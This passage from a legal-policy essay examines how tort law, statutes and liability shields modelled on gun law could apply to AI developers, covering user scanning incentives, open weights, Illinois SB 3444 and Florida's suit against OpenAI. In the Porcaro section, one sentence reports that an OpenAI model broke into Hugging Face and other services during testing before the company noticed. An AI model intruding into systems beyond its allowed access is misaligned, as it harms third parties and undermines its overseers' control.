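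The plaintiff then has to show which model the wrongdoer used. If it was a copy that a stranger had modified, the developer would blame the stranger. Even if investigators recover the conversations, the developer can argue that a dozen other free models would have given the same help. Some scholars would make AI developers strictly liable, in which case the plaintiff would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to connect the model to the injury.

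This gives developers a bad incentive, because a company that hosts its model and keeps logs preserves evidence that could be used against it, while one that publishes the weights and doesn't see how they are used may never face a provable claim. Hosted services have a weaker form of the same incentive to delete their logs early. If a service keeps logs for 30 days, some records of an attack planned over several months could be gone before anyone sues.

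Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, although society relies on them to do so. He defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, and lists weight storage and open-source release among the areas where product liability has limits. But he concludes that lawsuits after the event are inadequate and that regulators or independent experts need to check developers' precautions beforehand. His conclusion is particularly persuasive for open weights, where the difficulty of proving causation makes the threat of a lawsuit weakest and the release is hardest to undo.

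### The case for open weights

Open release most clearly benefits people excluded by access restrictions. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing reached about 200. A hospital in a country that Anthropic considers risky, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and has no suitable ID, can use an open model for defence without asking permission. They can also keep sensitive code and patient records on their own machines.

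Open models also benefit researchers, who can examine their internal workings, retrain them and repeat one another's experiments. Much of this is impossible through a chat window. The June shutdown strengthens this argument, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Researchers in the middle of studies that relied on Fable 5 lost the model that evening and had to wait almost three weeks to get it back.

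The third benefit is competition. Ergo costs about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on Amazon's coding test. Customers who can switch to an open model have some protection against high prices and arbitrary rules. If only a few companies can offer the strongest models, those companies also decide who may do security research.

The defensive argument for open weights is weakest at the moment of release. Attackers can use a new open model sooner than defenders can, because they need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to test patches and persuade users to install them. That favours a delay but doesn't justify keeping every model closed forever. A developer could first offer a new model as a hosted service, give vetted defenders the unrestricted version, and publish the weights once those defenders have had time to fix the flaws it finds. If other open models can already do the same things,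 waiting achieves very little. A model that could substantially help someone create a pandemic is different, because releasing it would be just as dangerous a year later.

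## Statutory rules, lawsuits and immunity

Most of the controls AI companies place on users today are voluntary. Anthropic designed its own access tiers for security work, and OpenAI decided for itself when its staff should call the police. A legislature could turn such practices into rules that apply in advance, as storage laws do for guns. Courts could instead decide after an injury whether a company should have denied someone access, as they do in negligent-entrustment cases. A legislature could also shield AI companies from lawsuits, as Congress did for the gun industry.

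### Rules written in advance

A storage statute specifies in advance how a gun owner must store a gun. The owner doesn't have to predict which child might get to it, and in many states a prosecutor can bring charges before anyone gets hurt. Negligent-entrustment law only requires a shop to refuse people it has reason to think are dangerous, and the shop may not learn whether it was careful enough until a jury decides years later.

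Rules written in advance work well for precautions that are the same for nearly everyone, such as a restricted default for minors or limits on copying model weights. They work much worse for decisions about individuals, because no legislature could list every message that would justify closing someone's account.

A victim who sues can also use the breach of a statute to establish carelessness, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The doctrine applies only if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose a statute bars romantic chatbots for minors, and a company lets a 14-year-old use one. If he harms himself because of it, his parents don't have to argue about what reasonable care required. But if an adult uses the same chatbot to plan an assault, his victim can't rely on the statute, because it was meant to protect children.

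Rinkerman explains that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway let the mother argue negligence per se against a chatbot company, based on a Florida statute against the online sexual exploitation of children. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning.

### The incentive not to look

Negligent-entrustment law can discourage companies from monitoring their users, because liability depends on what a company knew or had reason to know about a user. This weakness matters more for AI companies than for gun shops, since most of what an AI company knows about a user comes from its own software. If it scans chats for signs of danger, it will flag some people who later hurt someone. The victim's lawyers can then demand those flags as dated records that the company had a warning. A company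 that never scanned has no such records and can argue that it had no reason to know.

The pending cases fit this pattern. The Tumbler Ridge families can cite OpenAI's own review of the shooter's account, but the widow in the Florida State University case apparently has no evidence that OpenAI flagged that shooter's account.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose 100 of a deployer's users would each do $10 million of harm in a year. If the deployer doesn't scan, victims can rarely prove notice, so they win only 5% of the time. If it does scan, it flags 80 of these users and stops 60 of them. Victims of the other 20 flagged users can show a jury the flag, so they win 60% of the time. Victims of the 20 users the software missed still win 5% of the time.

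Scanning cuts the harm from $1 billion to $400 million but raises the deployer's expected damages from $50 million to $130 million. The table, which leaves out the cost of scanning, shows how other rules would change the deployer's decision whether to scan.

| Rule | Expected cost without scanning | Expected cost with scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only with notice | $50 million | $130 million |
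| The same, plus a single $3 million fine for not scanning | $53 million | $130 million |
| Liability for what a reasonable scan would have found | $490 million | $130 million |
| Safe harbour for deployers that scan | $50 million | $20 million |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $400 million |

The result depends heavily on how juries treat a flag that the company reviewed and dismissed. If victims of flagged users won less than 20% of the time, scanning would be cheaper than not scanning, even under the first rule. A deployer that reviews flags carefully and writes down its reasons therefore faces less legal risk from its own records. Large deployers already scan, presumably because a massacre planned on their service would damage them whether or not they lost in court.

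Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about testing models. A company that investigates its product's dangers can point to its diligence, but it also creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. That evidence can expose it to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to test, but regulators can force them to. AI developers face much weaker regulation.

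### Making it pay to look

The most direct remedy is a legal duty to scan users' messages. A small fine won't enforce it, as the second row of the table shows, but a fine for each dangerous user missed could. Privacy is a harder problem than enforcement. Congress has avoided imposing a duty like this even for images of child sexual abuse. Online services must report the images they know about but don't have to search for them. If the government ordered companies to search everyone's messages, courts might treat the scan as a government search without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment generally forbids. California's SB 1119 addresses the problem of operators not knowing which users are minors by making them treat users of unknown age as children, but the public is unlikely to accept a rule that treats every unknown adult as a suspected killer.

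Making a company liable for what it should have known stops it from reducing its liability by not scanning, without requiring it to scan. The $490 million in the table is based on the assumption that victims win just as often when a reasonable scan would have flagged the user as when a real one did. Courts would have to decide what a reasonable scan would have found, and after a shooting almost any angry message looks like a warning. Companies would probably respond by scanning more and banning more harmless people.

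A safe harbour protects deployers that take specified precautions. SB 813, a California proposal, would have shielded AI developers that complied with third-party safety standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). This protection encourages precautions but leaves victims with uncompensated losses. In the example, victims recover only $20 million of the $400 million of harm that remains under a safe harbour.

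A narrower safe harbour seems better, because it would protect deployers that make honest mistakes without protecting those that scan conversations only to look careful. If a deployer reviewed a flag promptly, recorded its reasons and acted on what it found, the flag alone should not count as proof of carelessness. If the deployer ignored the flag, or closed the review without reading the conversation, the victim should be able to use the flag as evidence in court.

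Ramakrishnan suggests encouraging companies to investigate incidents by increasing their liability if they don't. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages for failing to investigate and disclose the incident, or for failing to employ independent investigators. It could also owe more if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable company used. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if it had not used independent investigators.

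He doubts that even these penalties would be enough. No court can collect more than a company has, so a developer that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to care whether a disaster costs one trillion dollars or five. A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit might even take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it. He therefore also wants outside checks before anyone gets hurt.

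Illinois has partly adopted this approach. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), requires yearly independent audits of the safety practices behind the most advanced models (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and that lawmakers delayed its start until 2028. The Act also states that it creates no right for private citizens to sue. Victims may still be able to cite a breach as evidence in an ordinary negligence case, since courts disagree about what such clauses rule out. A legislature that wants to allow or bar this use of a breach should say so in the statute.

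### Rival rules for liability

Scholars disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule because it covers every way a model can cause harm. That includes carelessly entrusting someone with a dangerous model that works as designed, which product liability may miss. Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers, such as people whose hospitals have safer software.

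He would extend negligence in two ways. First, a victim could reach a jury just by showing that the model malfunctioned badly, for instance by encouraging a suicide. Second, developers would owe a duty of care over financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it. The second change might help the woman suing OpenAI over her stalker's reports, because the main obstacle to her entrustment claim is that she was not physically injured.

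Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers strict liability, for two reasons that Ramakrishnan reports. First, some harm will come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a victim can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Second, even if a developer skipped a safety test, it is hard to prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release a model at all, much as courts have found it careless to release drugs that are too dangerous for anyone. He adds that judges often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear.

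Weil's argument is stronger for unpredictable models than for dangerous users. When a company ignores a warning about a stalker, the obvious missing precaution is closing his account.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would apply strict liability to advanced AI under the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, gives the example of an OpenAI model that, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so a victim could recover full damages from either. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical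 harm, whereas hacking mostly causes financial loss and stolen data.

In the table, strict liability gives the deployer the largest saving from scanning. But the example assumes victims can prove which model contributed to their injuries. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability makes evidence of causation even more costly to a company, which would strengthen its incentive to delete logs. The company might also refuse useful but risky customers, such as small security firms, because it would pay for their mistakes and receive only a subscription fee.

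Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would replace most lawsuits with contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each commercial use of an AI agent. A florist might get generous cover from the AI company, while a hospital would carry more of the risk. Companies that joined the system would be protected from tort claims. Ball thinks this would be more predictable than the "casino dynamics" of litigation, where a few lucky plaintiffs win enormous sums.

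He also outlines two compromises closer to existing law. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for limits on their liability, or earn a safe harbour by following industry best practices. He worries that politics could distort the regulator's decisions and that courts could gradually weaken the safe harbour.

Contracts work best between a company and its customer. A stalker's victim or a person shot on a university campus has no contract with the chatbot company. Ball says the contracts could provide for outsiders, but neither party has much reason to be generous to them unless the law sets a minimum. He also excludes catastrophic risks, because he thinks liability does little to prevent them.

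Negligence seems the best of these rules for decisions about particular users, because it can distinguish a company that reviewed a warning and made a reasonable mistake from one that ignored the warning. But it also gives companies an incentive not to look for warnings, so it needs to be combined with audits or a narrow safe harbour.

### What PLCAA stopped

The gun industry persuaded Congress that ordinary tort law exposed it to too much risk. From the late 1990s, dozens of cities and counties sued gun companies, arguing that careless distribution supplied criminals with guns and that the industry should help pay for policing and hospital care. The companies had won many of these cases by 2005, but they had to pay to defend them, and losing one could have been ruinous.

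In the findings of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), Congress said that companies that lawfully sell a working product should not be liable for crimes that other people commit with it. Congress also objected that plaintiffs were asking judges to impose gun controls that legislatures had not adopted, and that the lawsuits threatened a constitutional right by threatening the companies that supply guns.

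The Act ended most of the suits against the industry as a whole. In 2008 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of New York City's case, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American manufacturers had aided gun trafficking to drug cartels. The parents of a woman killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, also sued the online shop that had sold the gunman ammunition. The judge dismissed their case, and Colorado's own shield law required them to pay more than $200,000 of the defendants' legal costs.

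The entrustment exception mostly allowed claims about a particular buyer. Everytown Law cites a 2013 Kansas decision that allowed a claim over a gun sold through a straw buyer to a convicted felon, and a similar 2014 ruling in New York. Claims failed where the seller had no knowledge of the buyer. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, a court rejected an entrustment claim against the maker of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, because nobody alleged that the company had supplied the gunman. Another court rejected the argument that selling an AR-15 rifle is negligent whoever the buyer is. No case against a gun shop went to trial under the Act until 2015, when a court heard one over the shooting of two Milwaukee police officers.

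Another exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. The Sandy Hook families' entrustment claim failed, but this exception let them sue over the rifle's advertising. The manufacturer's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

PLCAA therefore roughly separates complaints about a whole industry from complaints about a seller that ignored a specific danger. That distinction is sensible for lawsuits over individual users, but the Act puts nothing in place of the suits it blocks. A manufacturer doesn't have to undergo a safety audit or monitor its dealers in return for the protection.

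### A shield for AI developers

In 2026, Illinois considered a liability shield for AI, SB 3444. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), differs from PLCAA in several ways.

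| | PLCAA | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Gun manufacturers and sellers | Developers of the most advanced AI models |
| Harm covered | Harm from criminal or unlawful misuse, however small | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Safety work required in return | None | A published safety protocol, followed until release, and a report on the model |
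| Carelessly supplying a dangerous person | Seller can still be liable | Developer protected unless it was reckless or acted intentionally |
| Status | Law since 2005 | Sent back to a Senate committee in May 2026 |

The bill would not have affected the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge or Florida State University, because too few people died. It covers large disasters that a model causes or materially enables, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct that has no meaningful human involvement and would be a crime if a person did it. An attack in which a hacker directs the model throughout seems to fall outside that definition, so the victims could still sue the developer.

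The shield would matter most for restricted biology models. Suppose a company approves an applicant whose documents contradict each other, and he uses the model to make a weapon that kills 200 people. Under a rule like PLCAA's, the victims could argue that the company should have known he was dangerous. SB 3444 would require them to prove recklessness, which usually requires knowledge of the risk. A company that never compared the documents would be safer from liability than one that noticed the problem, so the bill would strengthen the incentive not to check.

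The condition about following the safety protocol is also weak because it applies only until the model's release, and most decisions about who gets access come later. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a defendant's state of mind usually doesn't matter in cases about highly dangerous activities. Experience with guns also suggests that requiring recklessness makes a law less effective, since careless-storage laws appear to save lives while laws that cover only reckless provision have no measurable effect.

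OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The best argument for some kind of liability shield is that a single disaster could bankrupt a company whose model was useful to millions of people. That could justify a cap on damages or compulsory insurance, in exchange for audits that continue after release, but not protection for careless vetting. The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it does not appear to have passed since.

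Congress does not appear to have enacted an AI liability shield either. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers disclose how the models work. It would not affect most claims by ordinary chatbot users. Another 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability.

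Rinkerman notes that the White House called in March 2026 for a federal framework that would override burdensome state AI laws. States have kept legislating, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). A federal law that overrode only state statutes might still allow negligence suits, while one that also overrode duties created by judges could in effect grant immunity from those suits, even without using the word.

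### A suit without a private plaintiff

Florida is trying to restrict access through its own lawsuit. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The suit brings ten consumer-protection counts and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The state also wants a court to declare ChatGPT and Altman a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Cities sued gun companies on the same theory until PLCAA stopped most of those suits, and no comparable federal law protects OpenAI.

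A state suit avoids several problems that private plaintiffs face. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A consumer-protection claim can rest on what a company told the public about its product's safety, so the state may not have to prove that OpenAI had notice about a particular user or that the chatbot caused a particular death. The state can also seek changes to the product, not only money for past injuries.

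OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

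The injunction would go much further than the evidence on chatbots and minors supports. It would also let one state's judge decide how a company develops models for the whole country, at the request of an elected official who doesn't have to win a legislative vote. A narrower order could require outside checks of OpenAI's age prediction and its handling of flagged accounts, and require that the results be sent to the court.
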